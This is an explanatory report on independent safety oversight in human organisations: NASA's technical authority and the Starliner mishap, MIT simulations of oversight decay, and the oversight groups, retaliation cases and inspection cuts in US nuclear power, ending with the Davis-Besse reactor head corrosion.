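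NASA's formal dissent procedure was a poor fit for the Starliner dispute because it works best when there is a decision to challenge and a known person who made it. In the summer of 2024 the decision about the crew's return was still open. Nobody published agendas for the mission management meetings, so people went to all of them in case one produced the decision. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel later found that it had been unclear who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide. Charles Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, made the point at a public meeting, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*.

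Even so, the doubters prevailed, and NASA announced in August 2024 that Starliner would return empty, citing uncertainty about the thrusters and disagreement among its experts. Nobody had to veto the crewed return, because NASA would not put the astronauts aboard while its experts disagreed. Starliner landed safely in September, but another thruster failed on the way down. If the one remaining thruster controlling the same axis had also failed, a crew aboard would have died. Wilmore and Williams came home in March 2025 in a SpaceX Crew Dragon capsule.

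### Why NASA declared a mishap 20 months late

NASA's rules call for a mishap declaration after an injury, destruction of property or mission failure. Senior leaders can also declare a "high-visibility close call", as they did after Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019. They declared neither in 2024. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced that decision. He added that the Commercial Crew Program had at first investigated itself, which he called inconsistent with NASA's safety culture.

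The Type A mishap label matters because it requires an independent review. Precourt said that an early declaration would also have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. Tribou (2025), in *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, reported that the panel had initially commended NASA's handling of the mission.

In February 2026 NASA accepted the investigators' recommendation to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, citing the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage. Type A covers damage of more than $2 million, and Isaacman put the cost at about a hundred times that. The investigators also wanted the flight in NASA's mishap database so that people could learn from it. Isaacman acknowledged that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational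 decisions.

### Veto, consent and appeal

The effect of a safety authority's refusal depends on which power it has. If it has a *veto*, nobody in the organisation can reverse the refusal. If its *consent is required*, work cannot go ahead until it agrees, even if it has raised no objection, but someone more senior may be able to consent instead. If it has only a *right of appeal*, managers can overrule it, but someone above them has to hear its objection.

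NASA managers must get the consent of the agency's technical authorities before accepting residual risk, and the technical authorities can appeal decisions that go against them. Only the Administrator, who hears the final appeal, can override them, so an astronaut who refuses to board comes closer to having a veto than they do.

The head of an organization who grants a safety veto gives up a decision in advance. They have to choose the holder well, accept refusals they think are wrong, and not replace the holder for making them. If O'Connor and Scolese had held vetoes in 2006, Discovery might have stayed on the ground until NASA had a new ramp design, and Griffin would have had to accept the compressed schedule. But they might also have voted differently, since people may refuse more freely when their refusal is not final. O'Connor thought the risk was a close call, and he could vote no knowing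 that Griffin would weigh everything else.

Required consent demands less of the person at the top, who can still overrule a refusal but must make sure that people are free to refuse. Those who sign need data, time and some relief from repeated launch deadlines. In the five years before Starliner's crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a scheduled launch for 41 months. Leaders who override a refusal should also do so in their own name, as Griffin did, so that nobody can later present the decision as unanimous.

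Of the ways to resolve a disagreement, an appeal takes the most of a leader's time. Griffin sat through the review, understood the engineering well enough to challenge the models, and explained his decision. Isaacman said that in 2024 senior leaders did not do enough to refocus the teams on crew safety, and he held the then Administrator partly responsible. An Administrator can hear an appeal properly for one disputed launch, but would have to leave most appeals to lower levels if a formal dissent arrived every week.

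## The money, staff and expertise behind an independent authority

A technical authority can use its right to refuse or appeal only if its staff know the hardware well enough to argue about it and someone pays for their time. In the early 1960s, the human spaceflight programme funded NASA's Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance. By 1963 the office had disappeared from NASA's organisation charts, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted 40 years later. In R7.5-1 the Board demanded direct funding from headquarters, which would have prevented a programme from underfunding its own checkers in this way.

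An authority can lose the means to do its job while keeping its title and its place on the waiver form, and this is harder to notice than abolition. An engineer with too many waiver requests has less time for each and starts to rely on the project's own analysis. The best engineers move to jobs where they expect to have more influence, and managers then have less reason to consult the ones who stay. In 2005 a group at MIT tried to work out how this might happen at NASA.

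### The MIT simulations of 2005

Soon after NASA's chief engineer began setting up the Independent Technical Authority, his office asked the MIT group what could go wrong with it. The group was led by Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in complex systems. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the group's method, which treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, accidents happen when an organisation fails to keep its equipment and its own decisions within safe limits.

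The group first defined the hazard the authority existed to control as "Poor engineering and management decision-making leading to an accident". From this they derived requirements, such as putting safety first in technical decisions and having highly qualified experts make those decisions. They then traced each requirement to the people responsible for it, and found some gaps and some overlapping duties that could lead to conflict.

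They identified four general ways in which the authority could fail:

- It could approve something unsafe.
- It could refuse something safe, which would get in the way of NASA's goals and cost the authority support.
- It could take too long to decide, which would also cost it support and leave its decisions with less effect.
- It could decide well without changing how anyone designed, built or operated the hardware.

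Applying these to each office's duties produced a list of about 250 specific risks. For example, *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) lists ways the chief engineer could fail to maintain standards. He might never write them, write inadequate ones, weaken them under outside pressure, or fail to update them as conditions changed.

To find out which risks mattered most, the group simulated the shuttle programme on a computer. They used system dynamics, a method for calculating how quantities that affect one another change over time. The simulation had nine linked submodels:

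- the level of risk
- the resources NASA gave to safety
- the number and skill of safety staff
- the quality of their work
- the age and maintenance of the shuttles
- the launch rate
- how NASA learned from incidents
- how successful managers thought the programme was
- the authority itself

The links between the parts matter more than the parts themselves. For instance, successful launches raise managers' expectations, and the pressure to meet them draws resources away from safety. Years may pass before an accident, so the cuts look harmless and managers feel free to make more.

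The group ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying the settings for the authority by up to 30 per cent. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority quickly became fully effective, then slowly became less so. Success made managers complacent, the quality of safety analysis slipped, and resources went to more urgent work. The decline eventually levelled off, and risk stayed low for most of the simulated period.

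In the other pattern, the authority rose just as fast and then collapsed. This happened when it had some combination of too few staff, too little money or support, and no power over operational decisions. Past a certain point, the decline became self-reinforcing and accidents became frequent. NASA then put more resources into safety, but the authority had lost too much credibility to use them well. Its overloaded staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

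In an earlier version of the simulation, giving more work to contractors barely changed the risk until NASA could no longer integrate the work and oversee its safety. After that point, risk climbed steeply. Dulac and colleagues gave no figure for where that point lies.

These results come from a model, not from observation, and the group's assumptions account for much of what they found. They built the model from Leveson's long experience of NASA, interviews, books and accident reports, including the Columbia report. Those reports had blamed complacency and budget pressure, so the model contained both from the start. The slow decline depends on the assumption that success makes managers relax, and the collapse on the assumption that credibility attracts good people, who in turn bring credibility. An early run suggested that an independent authority would greatly reduce risk, but that result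 was close to inevitable because the group had represented the authority by assuming better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety staff.

The three-quarters figure is the share of runs, within a range the modellers chose, that went well. It does not mean that NASA had a 75 per cent chance of success. The runs covered 1,000 months, or about 83 years, whereas the shuttle flew for 30 years. The group also warned that their model needed updating because NASA was changing so fast. In 2006 the agency replaced the design they had studied, so nobody can now check the forecast against what would have happened.

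The most convincing finding, which does not depend on a simulation, is that the authority's senior engineers, known as technical warrant holders, could be fully independent and still base decisions on information from people under schedule pressure. Warrant holders had their own budgets and managers, but they relied on safety analyses by people outside the authority and on "trusted agents", engineers who also worked on the projects and had no such protection.

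In a later model of NASA's programme to return to the Moon, Dulac and colleagues found that appointing highly regarded engineers to safety roles made the finished spacecraft much safer, with little added expense or delay. They reasoned that other employees take such appointments as a sign of what managers consider important. The result again depends on assumptions, though 44 NASA employees helped develop and check the model.

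### Funding through the field centres

The 2006 redesign ran technical authority through NASA's field centres, whose operating budgets helped fund it. This stops a project manager from cutting off funding for an engineer who refuses a waiver. It does not protect the engineer from a general shortage, because a centre's operating budget also has to cover buildings, security and other overheads. A centre director whose budget is cut may have to choose between keeping a senior specialist and repairing a laboratory roof, even with no wish to weaken safety.

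NASA reviewed this arrangement in 2017 and 2018. The review team recommended narrowing the scope of formal technical authority, but senior managers rejected this after reading comments from around the agency. They also kept the existing model of independent funding. However, NASA told its chief financial officer to identify the minimum core of technical authority that needed independent funding, along with any gaps and "potential overages". A minimum can protect an authority from cuts, but budget officers can also treat it as a target.

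The managers also ordered changes to agency documents to match how NASA was already funding the work. The review's list of funding sources included projects as well as the centres' operating budgets. It is unclear whether the changes updated the documents to reflect a sound practice or changed the rule to accommodate a gradual increase in project funding.

### The Voyager Declaration

The cost of the authority came up again at a NASA town hall on 25 June 2025, when executives said they wanted to make it more efficient. Vanessa Wyche, the acting associate administrator, asked "how much should we be spending on oversight?" NASA was then losing staff quickly, from more than 18,000 employees in January 2025 to an expected 14,000 or so a year later, according to Flying's *More Than 4,000 Personnel to Leave NASA* (2025). About 3,870 people were leaving under two rounds of voluntary deferred resignation.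 These figures cover every kind of job, so they do not show how many technical authorities left.

In July, 287 current and former NASA employees published a protest addressed to Sean Duffy, the interim Administrator. Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration* contains the full text, which covers budget cuts, cancelled missions and staff losses as well as technical authority. The signatories objected to any change to technical authority for reasons other than safety and mission success, especially changes in anticipation of budget cuts. They called the document a formal dissent and sent it to Duffy because the Administrator is the last step in the chain for such dissents.

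NASA's press secretary, Bethany Stevens, replied that the agency would "never compromise on safety" and would design any reductions to protect safety-critical roles. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut who signed the letter, told CNN (*In Scathing Letter, NASA Workers Rebuke 'Rapid and Wasteful Changes' at Agency*, 2025) that NASA might have become too risk-averse since Columbia and that some changes to the authority might be welcome. He signed because he had little confidence that this administration would make them carefully.

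The declaration is weak evidence about the state of the authority itself, because the signatories were a small, self-selected group and the executives had raised a question about cost without announcing a specific change. The lack of a settled decision for Duffy to review also made it an awkward formal dissent. It is more informative that 156 of the 287 signatories withheld their names, even though NASA promises dissenters no retribution. They had some reason for caution, as the Environmental Protection Agency had put about 140 people on leave that month over a similar letter.

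### The Advisory Panel's 2025 report and NASA's response

In its annual report for 2025, published in February 2026, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel named technical authority as one of several connected problems, along with workforce, budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft. SpaceQ's *NASA Faces Structural and Budgetary Challenges in Low Earth Orbit* quotes the panel as saying people had left NASA in 2025 "at a rate not seen in years". The panel expected a workforce of about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960.

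The losses make the panel's complaint about service contracts, such as the one for Starliner, more serious. An agency with fewer experienced engineers has fewer people who could spot a flaw in a contractor's design, and a service contract gives them less to examine. The panel recommended that every contract give NASA enough technical insight and oversight to match its responsibility for managing risk. The contracting problem predates the departures, since the panel's previous report had also raised it, according to Safety+Health's *NASA advisory panel looks at contractor safety, Mars mission risks*.

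The panel also praised NASA for improving its management of risk during a turbulent year. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, accepted much of the criticism. He said that NASA would move contractor roles into the civil service and decide more carefully when to build, buy or contract for a service. He also ended a long hiring freeze. NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon* describes NASA Force, a scheme that recruits technical staff for two years, with the possibility of a permanent job.

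Bringing work back in-house moves NASA away from the danger point in the MIT group's contracting scenario. But new recruits do not quickly replace what experienced engineers knew, and two years is a short time to earn the standing to refuse a project manager.

NASA said that making its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, chief engineer as well would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions". He also gave up some line management in the May 2026 reorganisation, before which the mission directorates had reported through him. He still seems to deal with schedules, however. *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA* (Cowing, 2026) includes a September message in which Isaacman told staff that he, "Matt, Amit, Jeremy" were pressing suppliers to get valves and other parts back on schedule. "Amit" is almost certainly Kshatriya. His involvement may help get the valves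 delivered, but he is also the person engineers would go to if they thought the schedule was too tight. Kshatriya's deputy could take on some of the load, but NASA (2026) filled that post only on an acting basis, from 1 November, after a retirement.

In October 2026 the panel was still concerned about NASA's use of commercial contracts (*NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, 2026). Congress had also ordered a study of cuts at Goddard Space Flight Center, and the National Academies scheduled a public briefing on the results for 4 December (*Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard*, 2026). *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard's Mission* (Cartier, 2026) reported that day that staff losses and the rapid consolidation of facilities had compromised Goddard's ability to carry out future missions safely. NASA's technical authorities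 come largely from its centres, so a centre that loses specialists has fewer people to appoint.

### Signs that an authority is losing weight

Outsiders such as a congressional committee or a safety panel can look for several warning signs, though they would have to ask for most of the data. Dulac and colleagues thought one of the best indicators was whether the authority could keep recruiting the most respected engineers, since people inside an organisation know which jobs carry prestige. An outsider could ask how many people apply for each post, how long those appointed stay and where they go next. Long vacancies and acting appointments are easier to see, but one alone is weak evidence of a problem.

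Workload is another early sign of rising risk. In the MIT simulations, the number of problems under investigation rose along with risk, while waivers piled up only once risk was already climbing fast, too late to serve as a warning. A short list of open problems can also mislead, because people may have stopped reporting problems to the authority. Comparing the list with a separately maintained problem database would help to show whether they have.

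An outsider should check whether the authority's budget keeps pace with the number and difficulty of the projects it reviews. They should also find out who pays the engineers who supply its information, and how much of those engineers' time is assigned to a project. Changes to funding rules deserve attention even when they look purely administrative. The best time to ask about funding is after a run of successes, when cuts to safety work are easiest to justify.

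Another sign is whether the authority still works after the people who created it have gone. During an earlier reorganisation of the shuttle programme, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that losing experienced staff could erode independence, and that the test would come after significant turnover at all levels. NASA's managers had the same concern in 2018 and ordered a plan to keep younger employees aware of the lessons of Challenger and Columbia. An engineer who joined NASA at 22 in the year Columbia was lost is now 45, and many of those who argued over the foam have retired.

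## Standing oversight groups at nuclear power companies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, sets the main safety requirements for US nuclear plants, and a company needs the NRC's approval to depart from its operating licence. Companies therefore have less need for officials like NASA's technical authorities, who rule on exceptions. Instead, they keep several oversight groups that check whether a plant meets its requirements. Most of these groups can only advise.

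### The groups inside a US utility

Federal regulations protect the independence of quality assurance staff, who audit and inspect work that affects safety. The company chooses which level of management these staff report to, but Criterion I of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the NRC's reactor rules, requires that level to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", as quoted in NRC slides (2009). The wording was unchanged in the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, an unofficial site, checked in August 2026.

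The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company with three nuclear plants, has its oversight group report to the top of its nuclear division. *Nuclear Quality Assurance Plan, TVA-NQA-PLN89-A, Revision 42* (Hulvey, 2024) describes TVA's arrangements. The table below lists them with the NRC's design for a safety engineering group and one company's employee concerns programme.

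| Group | Members | Reports to | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Full-time auditors and inspectors | Chief nuclear officer, through a general manager | Audits, inspects and can order work to stop |
| Plant review committee | Representatives of operations, maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection and engineering | Manager of plant operations | Recommends approval or rejection of changes |
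| Offsite safety review board | At least five technical experts, from inside or outside the company | Chief nuclear officer | Reviews the plants and advises |
| Independent safety engineering group | At least five full-time engineers on site | Senior corporate official outside power production | Studies operations and recommends improvements |
| Employee concerns programme | Staff who take complaints from other employees | Quality assurance, in some companies | Gives staff a route around their own supervisors |

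TVA's quality staff attend each plant's daily planning meetings but do not report to its managers. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, which ran several US plants, gave its site quality managers a solid line to an offsite manager and a dotted line to the site's vice president. According to the company's *Corporate Statement of Quality Assurance Policy*, the offsite manager reported to a chief nuclear officer who was also the chief operations officer, so one executive was still responsible for both the quality staff and the plants' managers.

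The plant review committee is part of line management. At TVA the director of operations chairs it, and it advises the manager of plant operations, who appoints its members. If the committee and the manager disagree on a significant safety matter, the committee must notify the site's senior manager and the offsite board in writing within 24 hours. The manager of plant operations then resolves the disagreement, despite being a party to it.

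The offsite board has a wider view and is further from the daily schedule. It reviews violations, reportable events, unexpected faults and the performance of plant staff, and must tell the chief nuclear officer about any safety-significant disagreement with the people it reviews. The chief nuclear officer also appoints the board's members, and TVA does not require any of them to come from outside the organization. Holtec, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, says its board includes experts from inside and outside the company.

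Both committees check decisions about whether permission is needed at all, a question that also mattered in the argument over the Challenger booster's 40°F limit. A company can alter a plant without asking the NRC if it concludes that the change does not require a licence amendment. At TVA, the plant committee reviews selected evaluations of this kind, and the offsite board examines a sample it chooses by importance to safety. A wrong conclusion outside those samples would have to be found some other way.

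### The safety engineering group after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC responded in item I.B.1.2 of its action plan by proposing that each plant add a group of engineers who would have no part in running it. In *Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG)*, Denton (1980) explained the idea to the NRC's commissioners, who had asked why plants needed another group and why it had to be on site.

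Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, answered that the engineers needed daily contact with operators and continuous access to the plant's records. They would work at the plant but report offsite, to a senior official outside the management chain for power production. This arrangement addressed the worry that independence cuts specialists off from the work.

The group would study accidents and faults at similar plants, assess the plant's staff, and judge whether quality assurance was working. In his comparison of the groups, Denton assigned none of these jobs to the two existing review committees. He did not want the engineers to sign off on work, because that would draw them into the operating organisation. They would have no power to refuse anything, so their influence would depend on how good their recommendations were and who read them.

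The NRC's *Standard Review Plan, 13.4 Operational Review* (1981) called for an engineering degree and two to four years' experience, and for a report to management at least monthly. TVA's current minimum for a plant's quality assurance manager is a high school diploma and one year of related experience. The people in those jobs may be far more qualified, but a company could meet the minimum with someone who would struggle to challenge an engineer on a technical point.

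The safety engineering group did not become permanent at every plant. The NRC applied the item on these groups to companies then seeking operating licences, and *Task I.B* records that the agency closed the item with no new requirements. In 1995 the NRC's *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* explained how companies could move some controls out of their technical specifications, the part of a licence that they cannot change without NRC approval. NRC guidance said that review and audit functions should go into documents that the companies control themselves.

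The operator of the South Texas plant applied to move its safety engineering group in this way, according to the catalogue entry for *Application for amends to licenses NPF-76 & NPF-80*. The NRC approved TVA's proposal to eliminate its independent technical review function, according to the entry for *Forwards rev 9 to TVA-NQA-PLN89-A*. TVA now assigns independent technical reviews to its engineering organisations. At each plant, the engineering manager reports to the site's senior manager, the kind of reporting line that Denton's design avoided.

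Moving a group out of the licence makes it easier to change, though a company still cannot change it freely. TVA, for example, has to send the NRC its changes to the quality plan and certify that they do not reduce its commitments. Even so, a company may find it simpler to merge a group of five engineers into another department than to justify to the NRC why it no longer needs them.

### One finding from the auditor to the chief nuclear officer

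Suppose a quality auditor at a TVA plant finds that a part in a safety-related pump has no record of a required test. If the auditor or the plant regards this as a minor deficiency, staff can correct it on the spot. They might find the record or test the part without anyone asking why the plant installed it with the record missing.

Otherwise the finding goes into the corrective action programme, the plant's system for recording and resolving problems. An operations support manager, who is part of line management, is responsible for that system. If someone rates the problem as significant, TVA must find its cause and prevent it from happening again. If the rating is lower, TVA must correct the problem but need not explain it, so a rating given before any investigation can mean that no one looks for the cause.

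Engineers then decide what to do with the part. They can repair it, rework it, scrap it, return it to the supplier or "accept-as-is", which means leaving it in place. Corporate or site engineering must approve accepting the part, but the auditor need not. Accepting it may be the right decision, since a part with a missing test record is not necessarily defective. But this closes the finding without changing anything in the plant, much as a waiver does. The site's engineering manager can also approve it while reporting to the person who needs the pump running. If the plant needs the part before the problem is resolved, it can use a conditional release, which requires its own reviews and approvals.

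The plant might instead argue that the test requirement does not apply. TVA's general manager for quality assurance interprets the quality plan, which gives the auditor an initial advantage that the Challenger engineers lacked. Plant managers who disagree can take the question to a senior nuclear executive and ultimately to the chief nuclear officer.

If everyone agrees that the part needs replacing, the "appropriate organization" must verify that someone has replaced it. An independent check takes place only where the corrective action programme calls for one, so a finding could be closed based only on assurance from the department that had the problem.

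The auditor's strongest power is to stop work. Line managers are supposed to stop unsafe work themselves, and quality assurance issues a formal stop-work order if they do not. The order lasts until TVA has evaluated and adequately corrected the problem. Quality staff can also escalate a finding that the plant is not resolving properly or on time.

Every reporting line inside the nuclear division ends with the chief nuclear officer. The head of nuclear operations and the general manager for quality assurance report to this officer, as does the chair of the offsite board on safety matters. The officer can therefore hear three views of the same problem, but can also overrule all of them when under pressure to restart a reactor. At NASA, the Administrator settles disputes and also has a schedule to meet, but is further removed from it.

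Auditors may also miss problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long criticised nuclear safety, followed ten US plants from November 1996 to January 1998 and counted more than 200 reported problems, none of which the plants' internal auditors had found (UCS, 1998). Workers and NRC inspectors found some, and others became obvious when equipment broke. The figures are old, and they leave out any problems that auditing prevented. But the auditors' failure to find any of the reported problems suggests that they were mostly checking other things.

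### The French and British designs

Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned company that runs France's power reactors, has an inspector general for nuclear safety and radiation protection who reports to the head of the company. This puts the post above the executives who run the reactors, one level higher than TVA's general manager for quality assurance. EDF also publishes the inspector general's report every year, whereas the minutes of TVA's offsite board go to TVA's chief nuclear officer.

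The inspector general advises and has no say over individual repairs, so much of the post's power comes from publishing reports. In February 2026 the magazine Transitions & Énergies wrote in a headline that the latest report illustrated the considerable challenges EDF faced. EDF's managers would find it hard to quietly ignore the report after that.

Inspectors general may also write more cautiously if they expect others to use their published reports in a different argument. The February 2025 report discussed the technical and economic risks of adding large amounts of wind and solar power to the French grid. AASSDN's *Un rapport explosif d'EDF amorce la fin des éoliennes* (2025) used it in an argument about wind turbines, with a title that calls the report explosive and the beginning of the end for them.

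EDF's reactors are technically alike. ASNR (2026), the French nuclear regulator, says this has given both it and the company solid experience of how the reactors work. The similarity also means that one design flaw can affect many reactors, which makes it more useful to have someone at the top of the company reviewing all of them.

British nuclear companies have internal regulators, teams that inspect their own company's sites and report outside the management chain that runs those sites. The industry has published guidance on this work since 2014, most recently in the Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025). A standard condition of British site licences also requires each company to have a nuclear safety committee. The company can reject the committee's advice, but it must first tell the national regulator and explain why. At TVA, notice of a comparable disagreement goes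 to the company's own chief nuclear officer.

### Resident inspectors and INPO

Outside inspections help internal oversight groups by giving managers a reason to listen to them. The NRC must keep at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, according to ANS's *NRC adopts ROP updates*. They work there full time and can look at the records the company's auditors use. Leaving a finding unresolved is more awkward for a plant manager if a federal inspector may soon read it. One NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find", and described some of it as significant.

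The nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island to check its own plants. INPO's teams, which include people from other nuclear companies, evaluate each plant about every two years. INPO shares its ratings with chief executives, so people above the chief nuclear officer learn of a poor one. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs the company money. INPO does not publish the evaluations, which may make plant staff more candid with the reviewers but prevents the public from judging how strict the evaluations are.

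Denton thought in 1980 that INPO could identify problems common to many plants, but each company's own engineers would have to work out what those problems meant for its plant. He was right to want both, though even together they can fail. Neither resident inspectors nor INPO caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in time.

### Fear of retaliation at TVA

In March 2016, as TVA prepared to start the second reactor at its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, the NRC said operators there believed they could not raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation (Associated Press, 2017). According to Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment*, TVA acknowledged in its reply that some workers may have felt intimidated by management or thought that production came before safety. TVA agreed that the operations department had a poor work environment.

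An NRC inspection that autumn also found that, from November 2014 to August 2016, TVA had not properly followed a process for checking that discipline and dismissals complied with the rules protecting employees. *NRC Issues TVA Confirmatory Order* notes that this violated a 2009 order on similar issues. TVA settled in June 2017 and agreed to a long list of corrective actions, and the NRC imposed no fine.

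The best-known case began in March 2018, when the director of TVA's corporate licensing office filed a complaint about several colleagues, some of whom she supervised, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board (2021), the NRC's tribunal. NRC staff later concluded that TVA had retaliated against two former employees for raising concerns about a "chilled" work environment, where people are afraid to report problems. According to the NRC, one of them had complained to the employee concerns programme.

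In August 2020 the NRC announced a $606,942 fine against TVA and barred a former TVA vice president from NRC-licensed work for five years. TVA denied all four violations, but the NRC imposed the fine in October, according to Nuclear News' *TVA fined over employee protection violations* (2020). On 3 November 2021 the licensing board ruled for TVA on three violations and part of the fourth. Under the ruling, paid leave alone does not count as an adverse action against an employee, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Dismisses Violations of NRC's Anti-Retaliation Regulation* (2021). The board's majority also largely accepted the vice president's argument that the NRC staff had no evidence of deliberate retaliation, according to Conner & Winters' *Nuclear Employer Alert*. Five days after the ruling, NRC staff withdrew the whole case, including the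 fine, in *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action* (2021).

The Department of Labor handles complaints from individual workers separately. In August 2019 it ordered TVA to reinstate an employee with back pay after finding that TVA had dismissed her for raising nuclear safety concerns (OSHA, *U.S. Department of Labor Orders Tennessee Valley Authority to Pay Back Wages*). TVA contested the order.

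The evidence that Watts Bar's operators were afraid to speak up is strong, because TVA admitted to the problem. The 2020 retaliation case shows how little protection an employee can count on, though it is not good evidence of wrongdoing by the people it named. After years of investigation and litigation, the NRC could not sustain its findings, partly because sending someone home on full pay may not legally count as harm. Colleagues who see that happen may still decide to keep quiet. The case also matters because it arose in the regulatory affairs office, which TVA's 2024 plan makes responsible for dealing with the NRC and managing the offsite board.

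### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted to reduce its routine inspections. Together with changes from 2025 and proposed security changes, this cuts baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC cited improved performance since 2000, new technology, the 2024 ADVANCE Act, and a May 2025 presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry.

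According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC eliminated five of the resident inspectors' procedures, kept eight, and moved the parts most relevant to risk into other procedures. Since 2025, it had already been telling inspectors to check the minimum number of items under each procedure, instead of a number between the minimum and the maximum.

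The NRC justified dropping the five procedures by saying they had turned up few problems. The plants may do this work well on their own, or partly because inspectors check it. NRC staff must review the new engineering inspections after 24 months, which may help show which explanation is right, although slow deterioration in a plant could take longer to appear.

The rules may change. In July, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal to rewrite reactor licensing. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC's proposed changes to licensing and oversight would apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

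The NRC also expects many more applications for new reactors. That month the Government Accountability Office, in *Nuclear Power*, called on the agency to improve how it assesses its workforce needs. If the NRC is short of experienced staff, licensing and inspection will compete for them, and companies' own auditors and review boards will have to catch more problems with fewer federal inspectors checking their work.

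## How safety oversight failed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant

The utility FirstEnergy owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its subsidiary FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC) ran it. The plant had the usual oversight groups for a US nuclear plant, along with resident federal inspectors. Even so, acid ate a hole in the reactor lid, which workers found by accident on 5 March 2002.

### The hole in the reactor head

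At Davis-Besse, water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat away from the fuel. The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction. Control rods enter the reactor through nozzles in the vessel's domed steel lid, known as the head. The nozzle alloy resists corrosion but can crack. Water that leaks through a crack flashes to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry boric acid does little harm to carbon steel, but tests of simulated leaks had shown that a wet solution could eat away about four inches (10 cm) of the steel a year.

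The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes how the damage was discovered. A long crack in nozzle 3 had let water out onto the reactor vessel head. Contractors machined away the damaged part of the nozzle, and as they withdrew their equipment, the nozzle tipped over. Plant staff found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches (130 to 190 cm²) through all 6.63 inches (17 cm) of the carbon steel that should have held the nozzle in place.

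Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, which was meant to prevent corrosion, was left to hold the pressure. The lining was three-eighths of an inch (1 cm) thick, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). NRC researchers later estimated that it would have burst after another two to 13 months of operation. Coolant would then have escaped into the containment building, and the emergency cooling system would have had to protect the fuel. In 2003 the NRC found serious defects in that system, and the advocacy group Public Citizen pointed out that it might not have worked properly.

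### A decade of warning signs

Staff inspected the reactor vessel head by pushing a camera through small drainage holes around its edge. In 1990 engineers proposed cutting larger openings. Managers dropped the idea in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then put it off at least 11 times. In 1996 an engineer reported rust-coloured deposits and noted that the camera could reach only 50 to 60 per cent of the head. The plant closed the report nearly three years later, partly on the assumption that dry boric acid would not corrode a hot surface.

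In 1998 boric acid dissolved one nut completely and most of another on a valve elsewhere in the cooling system. FirstEnergy responded with a one-hour training session, which covered the red and brown deposits that indicate corroding steel.

Leakage that nobody could trace rose about tenfold in the last four months of that year. Acid clogged the air coolers inside the containment building, and staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. Staff normally changed the filters in the radiation monitors meant to detect leaks once a month, but eventually had to change them every day or two.

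The monitors' filters contained rust, which plant engineers blamed on an inspection powder or on corroding pipes and coolers. A leaking relief valve explained some of the lost water, but after workers repaired it in May 1999, the leak rate stayed at more than three times its earlier level. FirstEnergy installed extra air filters, moved the monitors' sampling points, and asked the NRC to relax a rule that could force a shutdown when monitors were out of service. The NRC agreed in November 1999, the same month a laboratory told the company that the rust particles probably came from a steam leak.

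When the plant shut down to refuel in spring 2000, red, lava-like deposits were coming out of the drainage holes. On videotape, people inspecting the reactor head talked about "mountains" of boric acid. A crew started washing it off with hot water, but someone removed the equipment after one day without consulting the engineer in charge. Workers reinstalled the head on schedule, with deposits still near the centre.

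A year later a Davis-Besse engineer gave a talk about the corroded valve at an industry workshop. The final slide read, "May your boric acid always be white!" One lesson of the talk was that staff had failed to recognise what red and brown deposits meant.

### What each oversight group did

Two inquiries in 2002 examined the plant's oversight. The NRC's task force studied the plant and the NRC itself. A FENOC team, made up largely of staff from the company's other plants, with outside consultants, interviewed more than 120 people and published its conclusions in *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002).

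Each system engineer looked after several of the plant's systems. These engineers were part of line management, but the independent groups relied on their reports. From 1991 to 2001 the plant's engineering staff shrank from 218 to 123. By 2002, 11 of the 21 system engineers had less than three years' experience in the role. Some problems went unreported because managers often assigned the repair to whoever had reported the fault.

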